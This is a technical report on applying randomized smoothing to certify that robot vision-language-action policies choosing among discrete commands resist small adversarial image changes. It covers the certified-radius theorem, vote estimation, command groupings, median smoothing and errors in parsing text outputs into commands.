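# Randomized smoothing for robot policies that output discrete commands

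## What randomized smoothing guarantees for a robot that chooses among commands

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to a model's input don't change its output. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, but the mathematics also applies to a robot that picks each action from a fixed list. Suppose a service robot is rolling toward a person in a corridor, and its control model returns the command base-stop for the camera image. An attacker then shifts many pixel values by amounts too small to see, and the model returns base-forward instead. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an adversary can usually find such an alteration for an image that a neural network classifies correctly. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026)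 reports the same weakness in robot policies.

A certificate proves that no alteration of one particular image, up to a certain size, will change the command, whichever algorithm the attacker used. Size here means L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) lists five published attack methods as examples. Neither these nor any future attack can alter the prediction if the change is smaller than the certified size.

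Surviving known attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that when a defence holds up in testing, a tester can conclude only that one specific attack failed to find a damaging change. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Most of the evidence on robots is of this kind. According to *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), most evaluations measure either task success under an attack that lasts the whole episode or how far the robot's actions deviate during the attack. Zhang and colleagues raised the average success of a physical robot under printed adversarial patches from 20.3% to 45.8%. This gain is useful, but it was measured only against the attacks they ran, and they identify limits in attack coverage. *CertVLA* (2026) also notes that observed robustness gives no guarantee for an individual run against an attacker who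 adapts to the defence.

### Policies that output commands and policies that output motion

The control model in the corridor is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which maps camera images and a written or spoken instruction to robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which takes an image and text and produces text. They add a component for actions and train the combined model on recordings of robot movements, as *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes.

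Some VLA policies represent actions as text. Their developers divide each coordinate of the movement into bins, and the model predicts bins the way a language model predicts words. RT-2, an early example, writes the bin numbers as a string of integers, while OpenVLA reuses the rarest tokens in its language model's vocabulary as names for the bins (*Physical AI*, 2026). Another model, VLM2VLA, expresses its commands in ordinary words, according to *ActionPiece* (2026).

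The other family outputs real numbers, which allows finer control. In π0, the reference design, a vision-language backbone processes the image and the instruction, and a separate, smaller network generates an action chunk, a short sequence of continuous movements. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) associates token prediction with early VLA policies and continuous generators with more recent ones. There are also hybrids, such as π0.5, which learns from action tokens in its first phase of training and gains a continuous generator in the second.

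Smoothing counts votes, so it needs different runs of a policy to be able to return exactly the same output. Runs that return commands can agree in this way, but runs that return real numbers will almost never agree to the last decimal. *CertVLA* makes the related point that defences that depend on exact agreement between predictions do not suit continuous action chunks. The guarantee below is for a policy that outputs one command from a fixed, finite list.

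### The smoothed policy and its certified radius

Call the policy as it comes out of training the base policy, and write it f, with the instruction held fixed. Take a camera image x whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every pixel value. Run the base policy on the noisy copy and write down the command. The vote share of a command is the probability that the base policy returns it on one such copy. The smoothed policy, written g, returns the command with the largest vote share:

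g(x) = the command c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose the leading command has vote share p_A, and p_A is more than one half. Then the smoothed policy returns that command for every altered image x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

R is the certified radius. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the probability to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. A policy that returns base-stop on 84% of noisy copies therefore has a certified radius of about one σ, and one that returns it on 97.7% has a radius of about two σ.

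A second form also takes account of the runner-up's vote share, p_B:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

With only two commands, p_B equals 1 − p_A and the two forms coincide. With more commands, they can differ substantially. Suppose base-stop gets 60% of the votes and four other commands get 10% each. The first form gives a radius of 0.25σ because it treats the other four as a single command with 40%. The second gives 0.77σ. The second form can also certify a command with less than half the votes, provided every other command has fewer. It is the general theorem of Cohen and colleagues, and it stays valid if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B. Practitioners use the version with bounds because they can't compute a neural network's exact vote shares.

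The theorem places no condition on the base policy. It applies to any architecture or size, and to random functions, such as a VLA policy that samples its output tokens. The guarantee is valid without retraining, but retraining may well be needed to make it useful, because a policy that has never been trained on noisy images may spread its votes across many commands, leaving little or nothing to certify.

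### Why the radius holds

The noisy copies of the original image form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and those of the attacked image form the same cloud shifted by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily.

The attacker cannot change the set of images on which the base policy returns base-stop, because that set depends only on the base policy. We know only that the set contains a fraction p_A of the first cloud. The attack succeeds only if the set contains too little of the second cloud, so we need to find the smallest fraction of the second cloud that it could contain.

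The worst-case set holds p_A of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second, so it consists of the images that are most likely under the first cloud relative to the second. For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of the two likelihoods depends only on how far an image lies in the direction of δ. The worst-case set is therefore a half-space, containing every image on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis testing, shows that no other set holding p_A of the first cloud holds less of the second.

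This reduces a problem with one dimension per pixel value to a problem on a line. Measured in units of σ, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from the centre of the first cloud. The attack moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ closer to the boundary, and the share of the second cloud that stays on the near side is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is the smallest vote share that base-stop can have on the attacked image. It exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the first form of the radius. For the second form, the opponent reverses the argument for the runner-up, placing the runner-up's votes where the second cloud is relatively dense. This can raise the runner-up's share to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ). The second form of the radius is the size of δ at which base-stop's lowest share equals the runner-up's highest.

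The half-space also shows that the bound is tight. For any change longer than R, there is some base policy with the same vote shares on the original image whose smoothed version returns a different command, so vote shares alone can't guarantee a larger radius. A small radius is not evidence that an attack exists, because a policy may be far more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the smoothed output is the same for every input, yet the certified radius is arbitrarily close to zero.

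### Estimating the vote share

In practice, the user has to estimate p_A by running the base policy on a finite number of noisy copies, and the estimate could be too high by chance. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures that keep this risk below a failure probability α that the user picks in advance.

The first procedure, CERTIFY, returns a command and a radius. It has four steps.

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, run the base policy on each, and note which command wins. This is only a guess at the leader.
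2. Draw a second, larger batch with fresh noise and count the votes for that command.
3. Compute a lower bound on its vote share that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the command with radius σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, meaning that the votes are too divided to certify anything.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose k of n copies vote for base-stop. The bound is the true vote share at which k or more votes would have probability exactly α. At any lower share, a count that high would be even less likely. The bound is calculated from the binomial distribution, without a bell-curve approximation, so it is valid for any number of draws. When the vote is unanimous, the bound is α^(1/n), which is always less than 1, so the radius is still finite.

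The batch used to pick the candidate command has to be separate from the batch used to count its votes. A command that wins a batch has probably had some luck, so its share of the votes in that batch tends to be too high. When two commands are almost level, either could win by luck, and reusing the votes can roughly double the chance of a false certificate, from α to 2α. Separate batches avoid this because the candidate is fixed before the votes used for certification are drawn. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes certifying robot commands, prints a version of the algorithm that takes the winner and its count from the same draws. Anyone implementing that proposal should use the original two-batch algorithm instead.

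A failure probability α of 0.001 means that at most one run of CERTIFY in a thousand returns a false certificate. It is not the probability that an attack inside the radius succeeds. If the lower bound on the vote share is correct, no attack inside the radius changes the smoothed policy's command, so the certificate can be false only when that bound is wrong.

The second procedure, PREDICT, is used during operation, when the robot needs a command but not a radius. It draws noisy copies, finds the two commands with the most votes, and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly produce the gap between them. If so, it abstains. Otherwise, it returns the command with the most votes. With probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either abstains or returns the smoothed policy's true command. It needs far fewer draws than the first procedure because identifying the leading command is easier than estimating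 the size of its lead. With α at 0.001 and 100 votes split between two commands, the leading command needs at least 67 votes for PREDICT to return it.

An attacker inside the certified radius can't turn base-stop into base-forward, but may be able to make PREDICT return no command. A change just inside the radius can push the leading command's vote share down to barely above one half. The smoothed policy's command is still the same, but with a limited number of draws PREDICT will often abstain. If that matters, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading command keeps a clear margin. It probably does matter for a robot, which has to do something even when no command comes back.

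### An example with two commands

Suppose the command list contains only base-stop and base-forward, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. In the first batch, the policy outputs base-stop for 93 of 100 noisy copies of the corridor image, so base-stop becomes the candidate. In the second batch, it outputs base-stop for 950 of 1,000 new noisy copies.

The observed share is 0.95, and the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 0.925. Φ⁻¹(0.925) is about 1.44, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.44, or 0.36. Using the raw 0.95 would have given 0.41; the difference is the price of allowing for luck. Other vote counts, with the same settings, come out like this:

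| Votes for base-stop out of 1,000 | Lower bound on vote share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.993 | radius 0.62 |
| 950 | 0.925 | radius 0.36 |
| 800 | 0.758 | radius 0.18 |
| 540 | 0.491 | abstention |

In the last row base-stop is ahead, but the bound falls below one half, so CERTIFY returns nothing.

In the 950-vote case, the half-space formula gives the lowest vote share that base-stop could have after an attack of each size. For a change of size 0.2, that share is Φ(1.44 − 0.8), or 0.74. It falls to 0.5 at size 0.36 and 0.44 at size 0.4. A change of size 0.4 could therefore flip the command for some base policy, though not necessarily for the robot's own.

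A radius of 0.36 allows a change of 92 brightness levels out of 255 in a single pixel value, about nine levels in each of 100 values, or roughly a quarter of a level in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against, since at σ = 0.25 a typical pixel value moves by some 64 levels.

The person running the robot sees only the image that arrives from the camera, which an attacker may already have altered. The certificate still helps because distance is symmetric. If CERTIFY returns base-stop with radius 0.36 on the image that arrived, then every image within 0.36 of it also gives base-stop, including the clean image if the attacker's change was smaller than 0.36.

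### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate applies only to the smoothed policy. The base policy may return base-stop on the clean image and base-forward on an attacked one well inside the radius. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which covers the vote over many noisy copies of an image rather than the base policy's output on a single image. If the robot runs the base policy directly, its actions have no certificate, no matter how many images were certified beforehand. To get the guarantee, the robot has to act on the vote, which requires many runs of the model for each command.

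Smoothing also reduces performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies agents that plan routes around one another, a much simpler setting than a VLA policy. Smoothing the policies at σ = 0.10 cut the success rate to about 65% even without an attack. The researchers therefore deploy the unsmoothed policy and report the certified radius as a check on how smooth it is. This is reasonable as long as nobody reads the radius as a guarantee for the deployed policy, which is an easy mistake to make. Seferis and colleagues, for example, describe one of their own theorems as a bound on the robustness of the "original" model, although the result they build on holds only for the smoothed one.

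The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the command is right. If the base policy mistakes a person in the corridor for a coat stand on nearly every noisy copy, CERTIFY will return base-forward with a large radius, and the certificate will be valid even though the robot keeps driving forward. Such cases are common in image classification. Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 draws per image. The prediction was correct for 69% of images. For 30%, it matched the smoothed classifier's output, but that output was wrong. The procedure abstained on the remaining 1%.

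The certificate also covers a single decision on a single image, so it guarantees little about the rest of the robot's run. In reinforcement learning, "policy smoothing" refers to a different guarantee. As *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes it, policy smoothing adds noise to the agent's observation at every step and certifies a lower bound on the agent's expected reward over the whole run. An agent with a high expected reward can still choose a wrong command at any given step.

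### Free text, and the proposal of Seferis and colleagues

Smoothing needs a fixed set of classes, which a vision-language model doesn't naturally have because it outputs text. Treating every possible answer as a separate class gives on the order of Tᴸ classes, where T is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and L is the maximum answer length in tokens. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and a limit of five tokens per answer, that is about 10¹⁵ classes.

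That number is a problem mainly because it can split the vote. "Move forward", "drive ahead" and "go straight on" are the same command to a robot, but they count as three classes. If each gets a third of the votes, no answer has a majority and CERTIFY abstains, even though every vote was for the same action. Nirala and colleagues did not have this problem when they smoothed classifiers built on the vision-language model CLIP, because CLIP then picks from a list of labels that the user writes in advance.

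Seferis and colleagues propose restoring a finite list of outputs by adding a second step that assigns the model's text to a category. They call this step an oracle; this report calls it the output classifier. Votes are then counted by category. Together, the model and output classifier form a function from images to a finite set, so the theorem applies. Noise is added only to the image, so the guarantee does not cover changes to the written instruction. Seferis and colleagues set out three cases.

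In content moderation, another language model classifies each response as harmful or harmless. The certificate guarantees that no small change to the image turns a harmless response, such as a refusal, into a harmful one. The drawback, which the paper acknowledges, is that the smoothed system returns a label instead of an answer.

For robots, the categories are commands. The paper's example is Stretch 3, a service robot, with base-forward, base-backward and base-stop for the wheels, gripper-open and gripper-close for the hand, and arm-raise for the arm. Speed is part of the name, as in base-turn-left-slow and base-turn-left-fast. If the policy always outputs one of these commands, smoothing applies directly. If it sometimes misspells one, a simple output classifier can map the text to the nearest valid command. The drawback that smoothing has in content moderation doesn't apply here, because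 the winning category is a command the robot can carry out.

The third case is free text with no list of possible answers. The output classifier, again a language model, compares each new answer with the answers collected so far. If the new answer means the same as an earlier one, it adds a vote to that answer's cluster; otherwise, it starts a new cluster. The system returns the representative of the largest cluster.

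The output classifier can make mistakes in all three cases, and the paper includes theorems for two of them on how much error the certificate tolerates.

The idea began with content moderation. Seferis's workshop abstract, *Scaling Randomized Smoothing to state-of-the-art Vision-Language Models*, distinguished only harmless from harmful responses and did not mention robots. The later paper, published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025, added the robot case as one of the three variants.

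Content moderation is also the only case Seferis and colleagues tested. They gave harmful requests, paired with images, to the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6 and measured how robustly it refused; an extended version of the paper adds a second model, Llama 3.2. They did not test a VLA policy, either on a physical robot or in simulation. The vote-share distributions plotted in the extended version come from image classifiers and from the same two vision-language models given the same harmful requests, although the published paper says that the extended version estimates the distribution "for VLAs".

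## Dividing the policy's outputs into commands

A developer has to decide which outputs to treat as the same command before counting votes. For the Stretch 3 robot, Seferis and colleagues list actions of the base, the gripper and the arm, and split some of these into slow and fast versions. The choice of list affects how often CERTIFY abstains and what a certificate guarantees.

### How robot policies represent actions

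A policy with a short list of commands can work on a real robot. In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a model in simulated houses and ran it on a Stretch robot without further training. The model takes a text instruction and images from two cameras and picks one of 20 actions. The base can move 20 cm forward or back and rotate 6 or 30 degrees either way. The arm can move 2 or 10 cm in either direction along two axes, and the gripper can rotate 10 degrees either way. The other four actions are pickup, dropoff, done with subtask, and terminate. The robot had a 56% success rate across four kinds of household task.

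SPOC maps images and an instruction to actions, so smoothing applies to it as it would to any VLA policy with 20 commands, even though SPOC contains no large language model. The certified radius would measure the combined change to both camera images. SPOC also uses earlier images as input, and the certificate covers changes to those only if they receive noise too.

RT-2 and OpenVLA divide movement much more finely. Each describes a movement with seven numbers (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper) and divides the range of each number into 256 bins.

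In another design, a language model chooses the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the mug", and a separate controller turns it into motion. Ehsani and colleagues describe language-model planners as increasingly prominent. A developer could restrict the planner to a fixed list of subtasks and smooth its choice among them, but the certificate would cover only that choice. If the controller also uses camera images, an attacker may still be able to change how the robot picks up the mug.

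Recent work on guarantees has followed the shift toward continuous action chunks. *CertVLA* provides a defence for continuous control, and *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that outputs 70 real numbers at a time. Smoothing over commands therefore suits older or simpler policies better than it suits most new ones.

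### One set of votes, several groupings

Suppose the robot is driving along a corridor, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. On 1,000 fresh noisy copies of the camera image, the policy votes as follows:

- base-forward-slow: 460
- base-forward-fast: 380
- base-stop: 120
- base-turn-left-slow: 40

CERTIFY abstains because base-forward-slow has less than half the votes. Using the runner-up's share as well doesn't help, because with the failure probability divided equally between the two bounds, the true share of base-forward-slow could be as low as 0.408 and that of base-forward-fast as high as 0.432, so either could be ahead. PREDICT abstains too, since a fair coin would produce a gap this wide about 0.6% of the time, and the limit is 0.1%. More samples would help very little, because even if the true shares were known to be exactly 0.46 and 0.38, the certified radius would be only 0.05.

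Yet 84% of the copies produced a command to drive forward. If the developer merges the two forward commands, base-forward has 840 votes, a lower bound of 0.801 and a certified radius of 0.42. The certificate then guarantees only the direction, so an attacker may still be able to change slow to fast with a perturbation inside the radius, which could endanger a person in the corridor.

The developer could instead separate the fast commands from all the others. The other commands together have 620 votes and a radius of 0.09. This certificate rules out fast driving, but the robot might stop or turn when it should have gone forward.

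| Grouping | Leading group | Votes | Lower bound | Radius | Change an attacker may still cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every command separate | base-forward-slow | 460 | 0.411 | abstention | any |
| Forward commands merged | base-forward | 840 | 0.801 | 0.42 | slow to fast |
| Fast commands against the rest | not fast | 620 | 0.571 | 0.09 | forward to stop or turn |

To benefit from a certificate for a group, the robot has to count votes by group before it picks a command. Suppose 30% of copies give base-forward-slow, 30% give base-forward-fast and 40% give base-stop. The forward group has a 60% majority, but base-stop is the most common single command, so a robot that acted on the most common command would stop even though the certificate for the forward group was valid. Merging commands into groups can therefore change the robot's behaviour without any attack, here from stopping to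 driving forward. Developers should be wary of merging several risky commands when their combined votes could exceed those for a safe command.

Once base-forward has won the vote, the robot still needs a speed. If it always drives slowly, the certificate covers the whole action because the speed is fixed, but the robot never drives forward fast. If it uses whichever speed got more votes, the certificate covers only the direction. With SPOC's actions, the developer can at least bound the error that a merger allows, which is at most 24 degrees when the 6-degree and 30-degree left turns are merged.

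The grouping can vary from image to image. In image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, the method in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a coarser label where the standard method would abstain. The samples used to choose the grouping have to be separate from those used in the statistical test. A robot could choose the grouping from CERTIFY's first batch, merging the forward commands if that batch is split between them, and then count votes in the second batch. Alternatively, the developer can test several groupings on the same votes and divide α among them. With three groupings, this lowers the radius for base-forward only from 0.423 to 0.416.

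### Ruling out one command

Sometimes the developer cares less about which command wins than about preventing a particular one. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup of hot tea, so it must not open its gripper, and gripper-open got none of the 1,000 votes. Its true vote share may still be above zero. If the share is p, the chance of seeing no votes in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives an upper bound on the share:

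p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n) = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0069

An attack of size ‖δ‖ can raise this share to at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.0069) + ‖δ‖/σ ) = Φ( −2.46 + ‖δ‖/0.5 )

The half-space argument gave this bound for the runner-up, but the bound holds for any command. Cohen and colleagues cite later work showing, more generally, that an image change of size ‖δ‖ can shift Φ⁻¹ of a vote share by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The bound therefore applies even when CERTIFY abstains instead of certifying a winner.

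An image change of size 0.5 can raise gripper-open's share of the votes from 0.7% to about 7%. For gripper-open to reach half the votes, the change would have to be at least 2.46σ, or 1.23. Merging all the other commands into one group, which then has all 1,000 votes, gives the same number.

However, a command can win with less than half the votes if the others are divided. The 1.23 figure rules out opening the gripper only if the robot requires a majority before doing so. If the robot simply follows the largest group, the developer has to compare gripper-open with another group. Here, base-forward has a lower bound of 0.801, so gripper-open can't overtake it unless the image change is at least

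(0.5/2) · (0.85 + 2.46) ≈ 0.83

This comparison uses two statistical bounds, each with a failure probability of 0.001, so the total is at most 0.002.

A few votes for the forbidden command weaken the guarantee but don't eliminate it. With five votes for gripper-open, the majority limit falls from 1.23 to 1.07, and with 50 votes it falls to 0.72. The developer should name the forbidden command before looking at the votes. To make the claim about any of ten commands that gets no votes, the developer must divide α by ten, which lowers the limit to 1.18.

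### Policies with 256 bins per dimension

Seven dimensions with 256 bins each give 256⁷ possible actions, or about 7 × 10¹⁶. The radius formula still works with that many actions, but the votes can split among nearly identical ones. Two outputs that differ by one bin in one dimension count as different actions, even if the difference is less than a millimetre.

One solution is to hold a separate vote for each dimension. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) addresses the equivalent problem for images, where the model outputs one label per pixel. Its method abstains on pixels whose votes are too divided and corrects for the number of statistical tests. For a robot, the union bound is a simple correction. If each of the seven dimensions has a failure probability of α/7, the chance of any false certificate is at most α. The smallest of the seven radii then applies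 to the complete action.

The correction reduces the radius only slightly. If the leading bin in every dimension has 900 of 1,000 votes, dividing α by seven reduces the radius from 0.56 to 0.54. A vote on complete actions could fail to reach a majority with the same outputs. If the dimensions vary independently, all seven leading bins occur together in only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the copies.

Voting on each action dimension separately can also produce an action that the base policy never chose. For example, a policy that controls three joints might move a different pair on each third of the noisy copies of its input. Each joint then moves in two-thirds of the copies, so the combined vote moves all three, although no single output did. The combined action may therefore be unsafe even if each dimension has a valid certificate.

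The larger problem is disagreement between neighbouring bins. If one dimension has a range of 20 cm, each bin is about 0.8 mm wide. Suppose the image noise makes the output vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 mm. No bin can then get more than about 15% of the votes. If the range were divided into eight bins of 25 mm instead, one bin would get nearly all the votes, provided the curve was centred near the middle of that bin. If the curve is centred on a boundary, half the votes fall on each side, however wide the bins are.

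### Bounding movements instead of counting commands

For numerical outputs, it makes more sense to guarantee that the movement stays within an interval. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, do this with median smoothing. They run the model on many noisy copies, sort the outputs for each coordinate and return the median. If an attack is smaller than ε, the median on the attacked image must lie between these two percentiles of the outputs on the original image:

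Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the outputs follow the 2 mm bell curve from the previous example, the attack can move the median by at most 1 mm. To allow for sampling error with 1,000 samples and α = 0.001, the user must take roughly the 260th and 740th outputs in sorted order, which widens the limit to about 1.3 mm. A complete movement needs such an interval for each coordinate, with α divided among them.

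The mean would be a poor substitute for the median because its worst-case bound depends on the full range of possible outputs. For a 20 cm range and a mean in the centre, the same attack could in theory shift the mean by 38 mm. The mean can also average two sensible movements into a bad one. If half the outputs go left around a table and half go right, their average goes into the table. The median is a value the policy output for that coordinate, but here its certified interval would span both sides of the table and be useless.

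Chiang and colleagues tested median smoothing on object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around objects. For the detector YOLOv3, smoothing reduced average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 48.7% to 32.0%. The score guaranteed against attacks of size 0.36 was only 4.2%. Part of the difficulty was matching boxes between noisy runs, because detectors return lists of varying length and order. An action chunk has a fixed length and order, so robots would avoid that problem, but the remaining loss of accuracy may not be small.

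Set-based verification instead represents a range of possible inputs as a geometric set and calculates, layer by layer, a set that contains every output the network could produce from it. For large image encoders, this set becomes too loose to be useful. Huang and colleagues therefore compress the encoder's output to 32 numbers and apply the calculation only to the small network that follows. They also train this network to keep the set of reachable actions narrow.

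The researchers' policy outputs ten steps of seven coordinates each. In the main experiment, a simulated robot puts a bowl in a drawer while its camera is displaced by up to 1 mm along each axis and 1 degree around each axis. For each of 200 starting positions, the researchers record the largest resulting change in the robot's continuous action coordinates. They use the 199th smallest of these values as a limit that should hold for 99% of new cases. Across three training runs, the median limit was 0.191 in the robot's action units with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.111 with set-based training.

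That limit applies to random camera displacements drawn from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the worst displacement. The geometric calculation does cover the worst case, but only for changes to the 32 compressed numbers. Its bound was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change that the researchers' attacks could produce, and more than 500 times as wide for networks without set-based training. Huang and colleagues also exclude the gripper from the limit because it behaves almost like a switch. Voting would suit the gripper well, so a developer could use voting there and median smoothing for the other coordinates, but none of these papers tests that combination.

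### Outputs that match no command

A policy that writes text may produce something that isn't on the list of commands, such as a cut-off sentence. Discarding these outputs and calculating vote shares from the rest can make the certificate false.

Suppose the 1,000 copies give 540 votes for base-forward-slow, 60 for base-stop and 400 unreadable outputs. Discarding the unreadable outputs leaves base-forward-slow with 90% of the votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.53. But an attack can also change which copies produce readable text. If the observed shares are exact, a change of size 0.5 could reduce base-forward-slow to 18% of all copies and raise base-stop to 29%, which would flip the command inside the supposedly safe radius.

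Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove that vote shares among the retained outputs can't guarantee any positive radius in general. In a published classifier that discards low-confidence predictions, they also found cases where the label changed inside a radius calculated this way. They fix this by keeping rejected outputs in the total, even if the system never selects them. In the example, this gives a valid radius of 0.33.

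Under that rule, the robot might act on a few readable votes when almost all the other outputs are unreadable. A more cautious developer could add a catch-all class and make the robot stop when that class gets the most votes. If unreadable outputs count as votes for base-stop, the result is 540 to 460, and CERTIFY abstains. The catch-all class handles text that is recognisably not on the list, but not text that the output classifier assigns to the wrong command.

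### Why the list should come before the votes

For free text, Seferis and colleagues build the clusters from the same answers they count, so the result can depend on the order of the answers.

The order in which answers are clustered can change the radius, even when the policy and its answers stay the same. Suppose the policy answers "go forward" 400 times, "go forward slowly" 300 times and "go forward fast" 300 times. The output classifier might reasonably treat "go forward" as equivalent to either of the others, but slow and fast as different. If "go forward" comes first, all 1,000 answers join its cluster, and the radius formula gives 1.23. If "go forward slowly" comes first and the plain "go forward" answers join it, that cluster has 700 votes and a radius of 0.20.

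The statistical bound assumes that each noisy copy independently does or doesn't produce a predefined outcome, but here the outcome depends on earlier copies. The smoothing theorem also requires the same categories for the original and attacked images, whereas this procedure may form different clusters for each. If all 1,000 answers differ, the output classifier may also have to make 499,500 pairwise comparisons.

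A robot developer can avoid these problems by writing the command list in advance. If that isn't possible, the developer can form clusters from a first batch of answers, fix their definitions, add a category for answers that match none of them, and count votes on a fresh batch. The definitions need a rule for answers that fit two clusters, so that each answer's category doesn't depend on the answers before it.

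## Accounting for errors in reading the output as a command

When a policy writes text, an output classifier turns that text into a command, and it can make mistakes, such as reading "don't stop" as base-stop. Whether a mistake affects the certificate depends on whether the robot acts on it. A parser is an output classifier that runs on the robot, which carries out whatever command the parser returns. A judge is an output classifier that only labels outputs when the developer counts votes, and the robot turns its text into commands some other way.

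### Parsers that run on the robot

*MapNav* (2025) describes a navigation model with a simple rule-based parser that maps phrases such as "move forward" and "proceed" to one action, and "stop", "halt" and "wait" to another. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the model and parser together, so CERTIFY can count the parser's results without a correction. If the parser reads "don't stop" as base-stop, the robot stops, so a vote for base-stop correctly records what the robot would do. The misreading may still be dangerous, but it is the same problem as a policy that picks the wrong command.

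The robot has to use the same parser in operation as in certification, so changing the parser's rules invalidates earlier certificates. Anything else the parser takes from the camera image must also come from the noisy copy. In *Scalable, Training-Free Visual Language Robotics* (2025), a language model names an action and its objects, and a second model matches those names to predefined actions and to the objects that a perception module has detected. To certify a system like this, the developer would have to run the perception module on every noisy copy too. Otherwise the certificate wouldn't cover attacks that change the list of detected objects.

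### Judges and the two theorems of Seferis and colleagues

A developer might need a judge because the robot's parser is inaccessible inside a commercial controller, or because the property to certify, such as whether a written plan is dangerous, isn't a command. If the robot's own parser is available, the developer should count its results instead of using a judge.

Let p be the share of noisy copies on which the robot would carry out base-forward, and let q be the share that the judge labels base-forward. The certified radius depends on p, but the developer can count only the judge's labels, which estimate q.

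Theorem 4.1 of Seferis and colleagues connects the two under strong assumptions. There are only two commands, and the judge mislabels each of them as the other with the same probability e, which is below one half. The judge's votes for base-forward then consist of the base-forward outputs that it labels correctly and the other outputs that it mislabels:

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Solving for p gives

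p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

Because 1 − 2e is positive, p rises with q. A Clopper-Pearson lower bound on q therefore gives a lower bound on p with the same failure probability. The formula is a special case of a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the general version to language models that grade other models' answers.

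If q is 0.80 and e is 0.05, then p is 0.833. The correction raises the share because the judge's errors remove more votes from base-forward, the more common command, than they add. The judge mislabels 5% of the 83.3%, which lowers base-forward's share by 4.2 percentage points, and 5% of the remaining 16.7%, which raises it by only 0.8 points.

Theorem 4.2 applies when the developer doesn't know e. The derivative of the formula for p with respect to e is (2q − 1)/(1 − 2e)², which is positive whenever q is above one half. p is therefore smallest at e = 0, where it equals q. The uncorrected bound stays valid for any e below 0.5, because symmetric errors move both shares toward one half and can only make a true majority look smaller.

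Theorem 4.1 is easy to misuse. Seferis and colleagues describe an error rate bounded by some small number, but when q is above one half, using an upper bound for e in the formula gives a p that is too high. Suppose q is 0.80 and the judge's true error rate is 0.01, but the developer knows only that it is below 0.10. The formula gives 0.875 with the bound and 0.806 with the true rate. A developer who doesn't know the exact rate should use the uncorrected q, if the symmetry assumption is believable. The formula can also give an impossible share, such as 1.02 when q = 0.97 and e = 0.05, which means that the assumed error rate is wrong.

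### Errors that favour the winning command

Theorem 4.2 can fail even with two commands if the judge makes one mistake more often than the other. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score is too high whenever the true score is below 75%. If a robot developer's judge reads 30% of base-stop outputs as base-forward and 10% of base-forward outputs as base-stop, and base-forward's true share is 45%, its measured share is 57%. The developer would then certify base-forward even though base-stop is the more common command and both error rates are below one half.

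Seferis and colleagues call the extension to more than two classes straightforward but don't prove it. I don't think it is straightforward, at least for Theorem 4.2, because the answer depends on which classes the errors fall into.

Suppose there are five commands, the judge mislabels 20% of outputs, and it labels an output as the winning command with probability q = 0.55. If its errors spread evenly, each wrong command gets 5%, so q = 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p), and the true probability p is 0.667. Using the uncorrected 0.55 is then safe because it understates p. But a judge might label any unclear text as base-forward. If base-forward is the winner, those errors all add to its votes, and 0.55 could overstate p.

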